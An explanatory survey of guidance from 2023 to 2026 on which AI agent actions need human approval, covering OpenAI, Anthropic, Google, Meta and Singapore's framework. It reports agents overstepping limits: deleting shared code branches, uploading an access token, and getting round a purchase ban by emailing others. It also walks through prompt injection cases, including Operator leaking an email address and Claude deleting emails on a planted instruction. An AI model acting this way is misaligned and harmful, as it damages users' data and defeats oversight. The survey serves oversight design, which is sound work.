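# Which AI agent actions should need human approval: guidance from developers, governments and standards bodies, 2023–2026

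## AI agents and the idea of approving only some of their actions

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal a person has set. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent told to file a month of travel expenses reads the receipts, fills in the company's form, submits it, and tries again if the form comes back. An action is one step by which an agent reads from or changes something outside itself, such as opening a file, sending an email or making a payment. There is no consensus on the definition of an agent, according to version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), but most agents plan, decide and act over several steps with some independence.

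Since late 2023, AI developers, governments and standards bodies have given roughly the same advice about AI agents. An agent may do routine things alone, but it must ask a person before doing anything consequential, irreversible or external. An approval is the person's consent, given before the action runs, and without it the action does not happen. An approval trigger is what makes approval necessary, either a property of the action ("cannot be undone") or a named type of action ("payments").

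### How one action comes about

The model inside an agent produces only text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request such as "search flights, Singapore to Lisbon, 3 March", which other software, called the harness, must carry out. Liu (2026) describes the cycle in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report. The harness assembles the instructions and the history so far and passes them to the model. It separates the tool calls in the reply from the ordinary text, applies permission rules to each call, runs the calls that pass, and adds the results to the history for the next round. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the same loop as one in which the agent plans, acts, observes, adjusts and repeats until the task is done or it needs a person.

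Approval happens at the permission step. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write three kinds of rule: an allow rule lets a tool call run, an ask rule makes it wait for a person's approval, and a deny rule blocks it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match, according to Anthropic's documentation. The agent product from Docker, the software container company, has the same three lists but checks allow before ask. Suppose a user allows all commands of the version-control program git but adds an ask rule for "git push", which sends code to a shared server. Claude Code asks before pushing, while Docker's software pushes without asking.

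When Claude Code pauses a command for approval, the user sees the command, a short description and a choice of answers, including one to stop asking about commands of that kind. If the user approves, the command runs and the model receives the result. If the user refuses and gives a reason, the model receives the reason and continues; refusing without a reason usually ends the turn. OpenAI gives developers a similar mechanism. In its example of a customer-service agent that cancels orders, the model can decide that a cancellation is needed, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects it.

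In these products the software enforces the rule. A developer could instead write "always ask before paying" into the agent's instructions, but then the agent asks only if the model follows them. IMDA advises against relying on prompt instructions where a system-level control is possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" them. Much guidance says that an agent should ask for approval but doesn't specify whether this should be enforced by software or written into the prompt.

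### Booking a trip

A user might ask an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference in Lisbon, keep the total under €900, and let the organisers know when the user lands. The agent might take seven actions, each passing through the permission step. The last column shows one cautious way to set the rules.

| Action | What changes | Where a person could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Read the user's calendar | Nothing | Allow in advance |
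| Search airline and hotel sites | Nothing, but the agent now reads text written by strangers | Allow in advance |
| Reserve a room with free cancellation | An outside company holds a booking, which the user can cancel | Allow up to a set price, or ask |
| Enter a passport number on the airline's site | Personal data leaves the user's control | Ask |
| Pay for a non-refundable flight | Money is gone | Ask, showing flight, dates and price |
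| Email the organisers | A message sits in someone else's inbox | Ask, showing the text |
| Add the flight to the calendar | An entry the user can delete | Allow in advance |

The user could also approve the whole itinerary before the first booking. Claude Code has a similar feature, Plan Mode, which Anthropic introduced because people stop paying attention to repeated requests and seem to care more about the overall strategy than about single steps. But approving the plan is a weaker check than approving each payment, because the fare can change before the agent pays.

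*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives one of the first examples in this literature. A user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, but it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have prevented this by making the model more reliable, the company running the agent by requiring explicit approval, the user by not letting the agent make purchases, and the airline by insisting on a human's consent. Of these measures, only the approval request works even when the model is unreliable and the user still wants help with shopping.

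### Levels of human involvement

A person can approve every action, approve some of them, watch and interrupt, or read the record afterwards. Scales of this kind are older than AI agents: the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. IMDA uses four:

- Agent proposes, human operates: the person reviews and approves every action.
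- Agent and human collaborate: the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- Agent operates, human approves: the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a preset amount.
- Agent operates, human observes: the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

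At both of the middle levels, a human approves only some of the agent's actions. The levels differ mainly in the threshold for approval, which is any payment at the second level and a large payment at the third.

IMDA drew these levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay itself has five levels, named after the user's role, and illustrates each with the same research task. An operator does the searching and reading while the agent offers queries and summaries. A collaborator splits the work with the agent and can edit or take over its share. A consultant leaves the work to the agent but answers its questions, such as which literature to pursue further. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An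 observer has a log and an emergency off-switch.

Singapore's IMDA left out the consultant level and changed the lowest one. In the essay, the operator plans and calls on the agent for help, whereas in IMDA's version the agent makes proposals and the person approves each one. Leaving out the consultant matters a little, because asking for someone's preference is different from asking for permission, and IMDA's scale has no obvious place for asking about preferences.

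The essay's main argument is that autonomy, meaning how far an agent is designed to operate without its user, is a design decision separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can be designed to stop before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow task. Rules about approval depend on something like this being true, because no one could choose an agent's level of autonomy if capability alone determined it.

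Feng and colleagues let the user specify in advance which actions need approval, but they leave some hard problems unsolved. Users may lose interest and approve actions without looking, and an agent pursuing different goals could exploit that. Agents may also struggle to tell which actions are consequential. They also note that an agent that can earn money unaided and one that can do so after a single click from its user carry similar risks, which is a reason not to treat an agent's autonomy level as a safety rating.

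### Approving everything, approving nothing

The most obvious problem with requiring approval for every action is delay. A user who must approve every file change and command cannot start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026. Being asked too often also causes approval fatigue, a decline in the user's attention. Shavit and colleagues had already pointed out that a user with many decisions to approve must make each one quickly, and so thinks less about it.

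Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it, and IMDA notes that it is especially likely when the system has performed reliably before. It overlaps with approval fatigue, but asking less often should relieve fatigue and does much less for automation bias. Someone who has seen an agent be right fifty times is likely to approve its next request, however rarely it asks. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, but only 13.6% of paid testers in a company experiment stopped a planted dangerous command.

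Letting agents act without any approval also fails, because they make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In an example adapted from the log, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name, though it might be a colleague's. Most of these mistakes come from overeagerness, where the agent works on the right goal but goes further than the user would have agreed to. An error can also carry into later steps, as in IMDA's example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders stock to match it.

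Attackers can also misdirect an agent through prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, email or file that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox in which one message contains an instruction to forward the last ten emails to a stranger. On the Lisbon trip, planted text in a hotel's description could cause the agent to send the payment to someone else. An approval request that shows the payee gives the user a chance to notice before the money is sent, whereas a log would show the change only afterward.

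Reviewing an action afterwards can fix only the damage that can be undone. Shavit and colleagues therefore propose a design rule that actions reviewed only after the fact should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

An automated system can also do the checking. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated reviewer, instead of the user, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In the experiment with planted commands, this reviewer blocked 89% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, so users still have to decide which actions need their attention.

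### Three recurring triggers

Three properties often come up as reasons to require human approval. A high-stakes action could do serious harm if wrong, whether or not anyone can undo it. An irreversible action has effects that are impossible, or very difficult or expensive, to undo. An external action reaches people or systems outside the user's or organisation's own. Paying for the non-refundable flight is external and irreversible, and for someone short of money it is also high-stakes.

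The properties often travel together, but an action can have one without the others:

- High stakes only: an agent locks every employee out of a company's internal systems. An administrator can restore access, and nothing has left the company, but work stops in the meantime.
- Irreversible only: an agent permanently deletes a blurred duplicate photo that has no backup. Nobody can recover it and nobody will miss it.
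- External only: an agent reserves the hotel room with free cancellation. An outside company is involved, but the user can cancel at no cost.

Guidance that names only one of the three criteria will therefore miss some actions that other guidance covers. But if meeting any one criterion is enough to require approval, people will get requests about blurred photos. Singapore's list, for example, names high-stakes and irreversible actions, and counts sending communications as irreversible.

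The properties can also change each time a tool is used. Anthropic points out that the same "git push" can be routine or leak confidential code, depending on whether the destination is private or public. A trigger that names a type of action is easy for software to check, but it doesn't account for such circumstances. A trigger that names a property covers cases nobody foresaw, but the model, another program or whoever wrote the rules must judge each time whether the property applies.

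Many organisations use action tiers, which group actions by risk and make each group allowed, allowed after approval, or forbidden. Dayos, an automation company featured in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT requests this way, scoring each type on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample later. Another 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, wait for an engineer to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of software into live use. Few lists of approval triggers include Dayos's third criterion, which concerns the reviewer rather than the action.

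### The texts by date

Guidance built on these ideas has appeared since December 2023. Most of it is voluntary, meaning no one can be penalised for ignoring it.

- December 2023: OpenAI's white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*.
- 4 August 2025: Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025).
- 25 November 2025: the version of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, that Singapore's framework cites.
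- January 2026: the first version of Singapore's framework.
- April 2026: Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*.
- 20 May 2026: version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, updated on 5 June.
- 2026: joint guidance from six national cyber security agencies, and the Financial Stability Board's practices for banks and other financial firms.

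## OpenAI's 2023 white paper on governing agents

OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* in December 2023, when GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Most of the paper is about who should do what to keep an agent from causing harm, and who is accountable for the harm if they don't. Human approval is one of the seven practices it describes and takes up about a page.

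In the cheesecake example, four parties could have prevented the agent from buying the plane ticket, so each can blame the other three. Shavit and colleagues therefore want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They think this requires agreement beforehand on what a careful developer, company or user does, so that after an accident people can look for whoever skipped a step.

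### Definition and parties

Shavit and colleagues describe AI systems by their "agenticness", the degree to which a system can pursue complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes and "with limited direct supervision". They draw no line between agents and other systems. For example, a program that can play any board game well can handle a more complex environment than one that plays only chess, and a car that drives itself under some conditions needs less supervision than an ordinary car. The paper therefore sets no threshold above which a system must start asking for approval.

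Responsibility falls on three main parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the product around it, including writing the model's standing instructions, connecting its tools and designing the screen the user sees. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. One company can have more than one role. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's platform, OpenAI is the model developer and shares the deployer's role with the firm that made the app. The customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user.

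Each party's share of responsibility depends on the setting. If a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, the doctor may bear more of it, but if a company sells the agent as a consumer app, the company may bear more. The setting also matters for approval, because most patients can't judge a proposed diagnosis as a doctor can.

### The seven practices

1. Evaluating suitability: the deployer or user tests whether the agent does the intended task reliably under the conditions it will meet.
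2. Constraining actions and requiring approval: a person authorises the most consequential actions, and the agent may not take certain others at all.
3. Setting default behaviour: the developer gives the model cautious assumptions about what users want and has it ask when a goal is unclear.
4. Legibility: the deployer shows the user the agent's reasoning and a record of its actions.
5. Automatic monitoring: a second AI system checks the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's goals.
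6. Attributability: in high-stakes dealings, an agent carries an identifier that leads back to an accountable person or company.
7. Interruptibility: the user can shut the agent down at any time, and the deployer or data centre operator can do so if the user won't or can't.

Shavit and colleagues call this an initial outline and say that the practices, even together, would not fully mitigate the risks of 2023's AI systems. They leave out protection against attackers who hijack an agent, although they expect hijacking to be a significant problem.

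"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" relies on human approval partly because agents are hard to test. An agent often has to get a long series of actions right, so even rare errors add up. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, an agent will complete a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time. According to the paper, until evaluation methods mature, deployers and users may have to rely more on measures such as human approval for high-stakes actions.

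### Which actions need approval

Section 4.2 of the paper begins with decisions that may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. Its one example of such a decision is an agent initiating a large, irreversible financial transaction on its own. Shavit and colleagues don't say whether size or irreversibility alone would be enough to require approval, so it is unclear whether a small non-refundable purchase or a large refundable one would need it. They also ask, without answering, whether some interactions, such as forming a legal contract, should always need the user's approval. Contacting outsiders does not in itself require approval, since the section gives sending an email as an example of an allowed action.

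The paper suggests that some actions should be off limits even with approval. It again gives one example, controlling weapons, and says only that a ban "may be prudent". Deployers can also make an agent "time out" periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises it, so that it doesn't run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. Elapsed time triggers this approval, whatever the agent is doing. All of these limits make an agent less useful, and the paper gives no method for weighing that loss against the added safety.

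The person approving needs enough context to understand what the action implies. Shavit and colleagues call this a key challenge but don't specify what the request should contain. In their section on legibility, they suggest showing the agent's reasoning next to the proposed action but say this may not work well, for two reasons. Research from 2023 found that a model's written reasoning sometimes differs from what produced its answer. The reasoning could also run to thousands of words per action, more than a user can keep up with.

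OpenAI's white paper raises the worry that people will approve actions too hurriedly, and asks whether practices such as minimum review times could keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". A later experiment by Yan, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises, suggests that the worry was justified. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and they explicitly approved most of the actions in which an agent overreached.

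An agent may also get round a restriction by persuading someone else to take the forbidden action, and it could hide the consequences from the user. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk on OpenAI's online forum, Shavit (2024) gave the example of an agent that has no purchasing tool but can email another party and ask them to buy something. The white paper's remedies are to route an agent's contact with the outside world through monitored channels and to run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, though the paper expresses doubt that the sandboxes of 2023 could hold a highly capable agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that access control can block a category of action but not a sequence of permitted ones. Any list of approval triggers that covers only individual actions has the same weakness.

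Approval can serve purposes other than catching errors. In a footnote, Shavit and colleagues cite the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who note that keeping a human involved may help to assign liability or preserve human dignity. But users could then be responsible for an action they approved without enough context to judge it, a problem the paper doesn't resolve.

### How defaults and shutdown support approval

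Default behaviour can cover actions that aren't listed as approval triggers. The paper suggests assuming by default that users would prefer the agent not to spend their money, which might have prevented the plane ticket purchase. Without information about a particular user, the agent should choose the least disruptive way to reach the goal. An agent with good defaults would propose fewer risky actions, so its user would have fewer approval requests to consider.

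The agent should also ask for clarification when it is unsure what the user wants, especially if the answer could change what it does. For example, it might ask "which kind of cheesecake?" to clarify the goal before choosing an action. But Shavit and colleagues warn that too many questions make an agent tiresome to use and may intrude on privacy. Defaults, like instructions in a prompt, work only if the model follows them.

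Users may need to interrupt an agent when they have approved something by mistake or when it has acted without asking. They should be able to withdraw one kind of access, such as financial credentials, or stop the agent altogether, along with any other agents it has started. Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause new problems. If it has invited two of five people to a meeting when the user shuts it down, those two are left with an invitation to a meeting that may never happen. The paper proposes that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that would notify them automatically.

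When an audience member asked in 2024 whether every agent action needs a reverse action, Shavit replied that some actions are impossible to clean up. Shavit said an agent should avoid those actions unless its service is so important that people accept being unable to shut it off, which would take far more reliability than agents had at the time. This is a good argument for requiring human approval for irreversible actions.

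### Who decides which actions count

The model developer can build limits into the model, the deployer can put them in the surrounding software, and the user can add more. Shavit and colleagues give no rule for resolving disagreements among the three, such as when a user wants to switch off a limit that the deployer considers essential.

The white paper asks how a user or deployer should decide which interactions need approval "as a function of a model's empirical reliability on that task and other factors". This suggests that requirements could loosen as models improve. But the paper doesn't specify how reliable a model must be for that to be safe, and its section on evaluation says nobody yet had a good way to measure reliability across the conditions an agent might meet. It also leaves open how a deployer can test that an agent obeys its limits, and how anyone can tell whether human oversight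 is working.

In the 2024 talk, Shavit said more definitely that approval was mainly the deployer's job. When a listener proposed that users set their own spending limits, as some do for cash withdrawals, Shavit called it a very good idea and added that deployers could offer options. IMDA later divided the job similarly in Singapore's framework, where organisations define the checkpoints and may let users add their own.

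### A paper that binds no one

The white paper imposes no obligations on anyone, including OpenAI. Shavit and colleagues write mostly about what parties "could" or "may" do, and say they have no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability. They hope the practices will inform regulation, contracts, insurance and the standards of care that courts apply. When the paper came out, OpenAI also offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on the effects of agents and ways to make them safe. The grant programme has since closed.

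In April 2024, Shavit believed that no OpenAI system could initiate a transaction without a review. Shavit was describing the products of the time, and the paper contains no promise to keep them that way. OpenAI's later product rules and its Model Spec are separate documents.

In the talk, Shavit was fairly hopeful that companies would adopt such practices voluntarily, because an agent's mistakes annoy its own user and bad reviews could hurt the company behind it. Shavit imagined a "Yelp for agents". The white paper has a more pessimistic argument. If a software company thinks a competitor is using coding agents without human supervision, it may feel pressure to do the same, even though every company would rather go slower. Both arguments can be right about different harms. A user notices an unwanted plane ticket on the next card statement, but a security flaw in new code may stay hidden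 long after the company has benefited from working quickly.

### Reception

Other researchers soon cited the paper, though often for points other than approval. *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024) cites it for the idea that systems have varying degrees of agency. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) list it in their references.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites OpenAI's paper for the position that agents must be architecturally incapable of tampering with a user's attempt to stop them. This is stronger than the original, in which Shavit and colleagues wrote that such a principle "could be" important and made an exception for life-threatening emergencies. For human approval, the report relies on other texts, including Singapore's framework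 and the documentation for Operator, a later OpenAI agent.

Later work takes the same approach to approval and is often more specific about who classifies the actions. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for working alongside agents, the developer marks every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, scrolling a page never does, and a language model decides whether each button click does. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage an error would do. Software blocks the actions on one list and allows those on another. Everything else, including any action that nobody thought to classify, goes to a person for approval.

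These similarities are weak evidence that the white paper influenced anyone. The paper itself called user authorisation "a standard way" to limit serious failures, so later writers could have taken the idea from many places. Singapore's framework, for instance, has closely related triggers, but its first version doesn't list the OpenAI paper in its further reading.

A later paper, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, also returns to the white paper's open questions. It argues that human approval is not a governance mechanism in its own right, because a policy must first specify when to request it, what to show the reviewer and what the approval allows in later steps. Shavit and colleagues had asked about the first two, but not about how far one approval should extend, for example whether a user who approves a hotel booking has also approved the payment that follows.

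## Confirmation rules in the developers' own products

The 2023 white paper gave one clear example of an action that needs approval, a large and irreversible payment. OpenAI published a fuller list in January 2025 when it released Operator, an agent that could order groceries or book a table in a web browser by reading screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI, like most developers, calls approval "confirmation".

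### Operator's rules

OpenAI's staff went through the tasks a user might set and the actions each would involve. They sorted these by how much harm could follow and how easily someone could reverse it, as OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains. Operator ended up with four kinds of rule:

- Confirm: the model asks before it completes a purchase, sends an email, deletes a calendar event or otherwise changes something in the world.
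- Watch: on certain sites, such as email services, Operator pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. OpenAI calls this Watch Mode.
- Take over: the user types in passwords and payment details, and OpenAI says Operator takes no screenshots in the meantime.
- Refuse: the model declines banking transactions, share trading and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job applicant.

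Operator's rules treat buying shares differently from buying shoes. Getting the wrong shoes would annoy a user, but OpenAI judged share trading too risky for Operator to assist with at all, even if the user approved every trade.

Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, requires confirmation only before the final step of a task with "external side effects". The software developer Willison (2025) published extracts from the prompt, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. The term covers more than external actions in the usual sense, since the list in another copy, *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, includes moving files and editing data. Intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, need no confirmation.

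Asking for confirmation once, at the end, spares the user many requests, but it only prevents harm that happens at that point. Rehberger showed how an attacker could get around this by planting instructions that sent Operator to a Hacker News account where the user was already logged in. Operator copied the user's private email address and typed it into a text box on another page, which transmitted the text as it was typed. The address leaked before there was any form to submit, so the model never reached a step that looked final.

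### Testing whether the model asks

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, the wrong item in a food order, and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

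OpenAI then tested the finished model on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. This measure, known as recall, doesn't penalize unnecessary requests, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%.

According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That is close to the recall figure, but the two would match only if users caught every mistake they were asked about. Suppose five tasks in 100 contain a serious error and the model asks before 92% of those. If users always notice the error, 0.4 errors per 100 tasks get through. If they notice half the time, 2.7 get through. In this example, the user's attention matters far more than a few points of recall. A user asked whether to save a medication reminder, for instance, also has to check the date.

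OpenAI repeated the test in May 2025, after switching Operator to a version of its o3 reasoning model. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a command line and access to services such as Google Drive.

| Product | Asked when it should have | Asked before financial transactions | Refused high-stakes financial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% (607 tasks) | No separate figure | 94%, in a set that also included other high-stakes decisions |
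| Operator with o3, May 2025 | 94% (same test) | 100% | 98%, as reported in July |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% (number of tasks not given) | 100% | 89% |

The drop from 94% to 91% is misleading. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives new figures for the two older models, 90.8% and 92.1%, which are lower than those OpenAI had previously published. The card doesn't explain the difference, though a change in the test or the grading seems likely. OpenAI also says that 91% is an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were grading errors.

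Reassuringly, the misses were mostly among less critical actions. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation every time before completing a financial transaction or changing who could open a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. OpenAI had also reported a perfect score on financial transactions for the o3 version of Operator.

However, ChatGPT agent failed to refuse 11% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 2% for its predecessor. A confirmation request might still have stopped those transfers, but a user who had asked for a transfer would presumably have approved it.

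All these figures are out of date because OpenAI's current agents run on much newer models. The scores are still a useful record of what training achieved in 2025, but they don't measure how often a 2026 agent asks for confirmation.

### From Watch Mode to Dots

ChatGPT agent kept Operator's main rules. It asked the user to confirm before making purchases or sending emails, and it refused to gamble, buy regulated goods or move money between accounts. Watch Mode stayed on for the rest of the task once the agent entered a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in bank account. OpenAI said it might revisit this.

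According to the AI Agent Index's independent *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the agent needed the user's input for some tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart. But when it asked for feedback and got no answer, it could in some cases continue without approval.

Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, make constant watching impractical. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and can keep working when its user is asleep or in a meeting. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes the controls:

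- When a Dot does background research on its own initiative, it has only read-only tools.
- Users can write Custom Rules that require approval for particular actions or block them.
- Sensitive jobs such as changing a password always stay with the user.
- A screen called Activity View lets the user follow the work and redirect it.

In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner and suggests two meals with prices. The user picks one, but this choice doesn't authorize the purchase. The Dot then shows the order details and waits for approval before placing the order.

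Custom Rules move part of the decision from OpenAI to the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says users define what their Dots can do on their own. OpenAI also runs a separate check before a Dot acts, and its launch announcement, *Introducing dots*, likewise lists action review alongside approvals. Custom Rules give users the freedom to set their own limits, which Shavit called a very good idea in 2024, but they also mean that two people with the same product may have quite different protection.

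The list of refused tasks seems likely to keep shrinking as agents handle more money. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots complete purchases for a limited number of US subscribers (Slashdot, *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You*, 2026).

### Side effects in the Model Spec

Product rules name particular actions. OpenAI's Model Spec gives its models more general guidance, which matters when an agent meets an action those rules don't list. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published with the current version on 29 October 2026, calls the Spec a public description of how the company wants its models to behave.

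A side effect here is a change that an agent causes while pursuing its goal, such as deleting a file while fixing a program. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI presented controlling side effects as a way to limit the damage from a model's errors. It told models to ask clarifying questions when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants, and to favour steps that are easy to reverse.

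Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the October 2026 version keeps the principle "Control and communicate side effects" but lowers its rank. It was a root-level principle, the highest rank, which neither developers nor users can override, and is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports the view of an AI model, Claude Opus, that it makes no practical difference because users could already authorise side effects. That is mostly right for a single action, since approving a deletion means accepting its effects. The new rank might matter more for a standing instruction, such as "clean up whatever you like and don't tell me about it".

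Three other passages that Mowshowitz describes also affect approval:

- Models should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This remains a root-level rule. Without it, a model that wrongly took a live system for a test might skip the request for approval.
- Models should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or taking it indirectly. This covers Shavit's example of the agent that emails someone else to make a purchase.
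- A model may point out that a user could regret something, such as sending an angry email, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision.

The last passage suggests that an approval request is better when it mentions a consequence the user may have overlooked. It also means an agent can't skip the request just because it is sure the user would have agreed.

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The Spec therefore describes OpenAI's aims, and only testing a particular model can show how closely it meets them.

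### Anthropic: read freely, ask before changing

Anthropic's August 2025 framework for trustworthy agents says that people should keep control over how an agent pursues their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. In its example, an agent that manages expenses finds that a company is overspending on software subscriptions. The agent can report this on its own, but the company would probably want a person to approve any cancellations.

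The framework's main product example is Claude Code, which at the time was read-only by default. It could examine files in the folder where the user started it but had to ask before changing code or systems. This rule was much simpler than Operator's because it covered every change, from correcting a typo to deleting a database, so nobody had to judge whether a change was serious.

Such a broad rule produces many requests, so users can give permission that also covers later actions. In the standard permission settings, telling Claude Code to stop asking about a command approves that command for future work in the same project, while permission to edit files lasts until the session ends. Since August 2026, an automated reviewer has answered most requests by default on several plans, so the read-only default now applies in only one of the available modes.

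Anthropic's browser agent has rules closer to Operator's. According to *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Anthropic, August 2025), users decide which websites Claude may access, and Claude asks them before taking high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Some safeguards for highly sensitive actions remain even if the user chooses a more autonomous mode. Anthropic also blocked whole categories of site, including financial services.

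Anthropic published an example of how such a confirmation can fail. In a test of an earlier version, a malicious email said that the user should delete messages for security reasons and that no further confirmation was necessary, and Claude deleted the emails without asking. Across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Those results are also historical, but the deleted emails show a weakness in any confirmation rule that exists only in a model's training or instructions, because text that leads the model to take a harmful action can also lead it to skip the confirmation.

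In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its counterpart to the Model Spec. It tells Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions, because pausing for a person is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. It also says that waiting can take a lot of time in long tasks, and suggests that Claude look for ways to keep its choices clear and reversible while it continues to work. For example, an agent could move old files to a temporary folder and, when the job is done, ask whether to delete them.

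### Google: spending limits and sensitive sites

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, say a person should confirm critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorising significant payments or changing security settings. The most interesting part of the paper is how it would enforce this.

It proposes two layers of defence. The outer layer is a policy engine, ordinary software that checks each action before it runs. For an agent that shops, the engine might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to approve those between $100 and $500. Its rules can also depend on earlier events. For example, after an agent reads something from a suspicious source, the engine might stop it from emailing outsiders unless the user approves. This partly addresses the problem of actions that are individually permitted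 but harmful in sequence.

The second layer uses AI models to assess whether an action looks dangerous. Díaz and colleagues include it because fixed rules can't cover every situation, though they accept that it can't give absolute guarantees. For example, a $90 payment to a fraudster passes the spending rule, but a model might detect that the payee has changed.

Google's Chrome browser combines the two approaches. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025), Parker lists three occasions on which Chrome's agent turns to the user:

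- Before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. Software checks the address against a list.
- Before it signs in to a site with a password saved in Google's password manager. The model never sees the password itself.
- Before it completes a purchase, sends a message or does something else consequential. Here the agent "will try" to get permission or hand the step to the user.

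The wording changes because software can check with certainty whether a web address is on a list, but it has no such list of buttons that spend money. The button that completes a purchase may be marked "Pay" on one site and "Continue" on another, so a person or a program has to interpret the page and can get it wrong.

Chrome also limits which sites an agent can read from and act on during a task. A second model can veto the agent's actions. This model doesn't see the web page's text, so text planted on the page can't reach it directly.

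### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly start from the action and ask how harmful it could be. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) starts from the agent's whole set of abilities and asks whether an attacker could exploit the combination. It concerns prompt injection, which no developer could reliably detect when Meta wrote the rule. Meta identifies three properties:

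- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input, such as web pages or email from strangers.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If it needs all three and can't start a new session with a cleared memory, it should not act autonomously and requires at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

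Meta illustrates the rule with an agent that manages email. An attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent reads it (A). The instructions tell it to collect private information from the inbox (B) and forward it to the attacker (C). The theft needs every one of these steps, so a developer can prevent it by removing any of them:

- Without A, the agent reads mail only from trusted senders, and the attacker's text never reaches the model.
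- Without B, the agent works on an inbox with nothing private in it, so there is nothing to steal.
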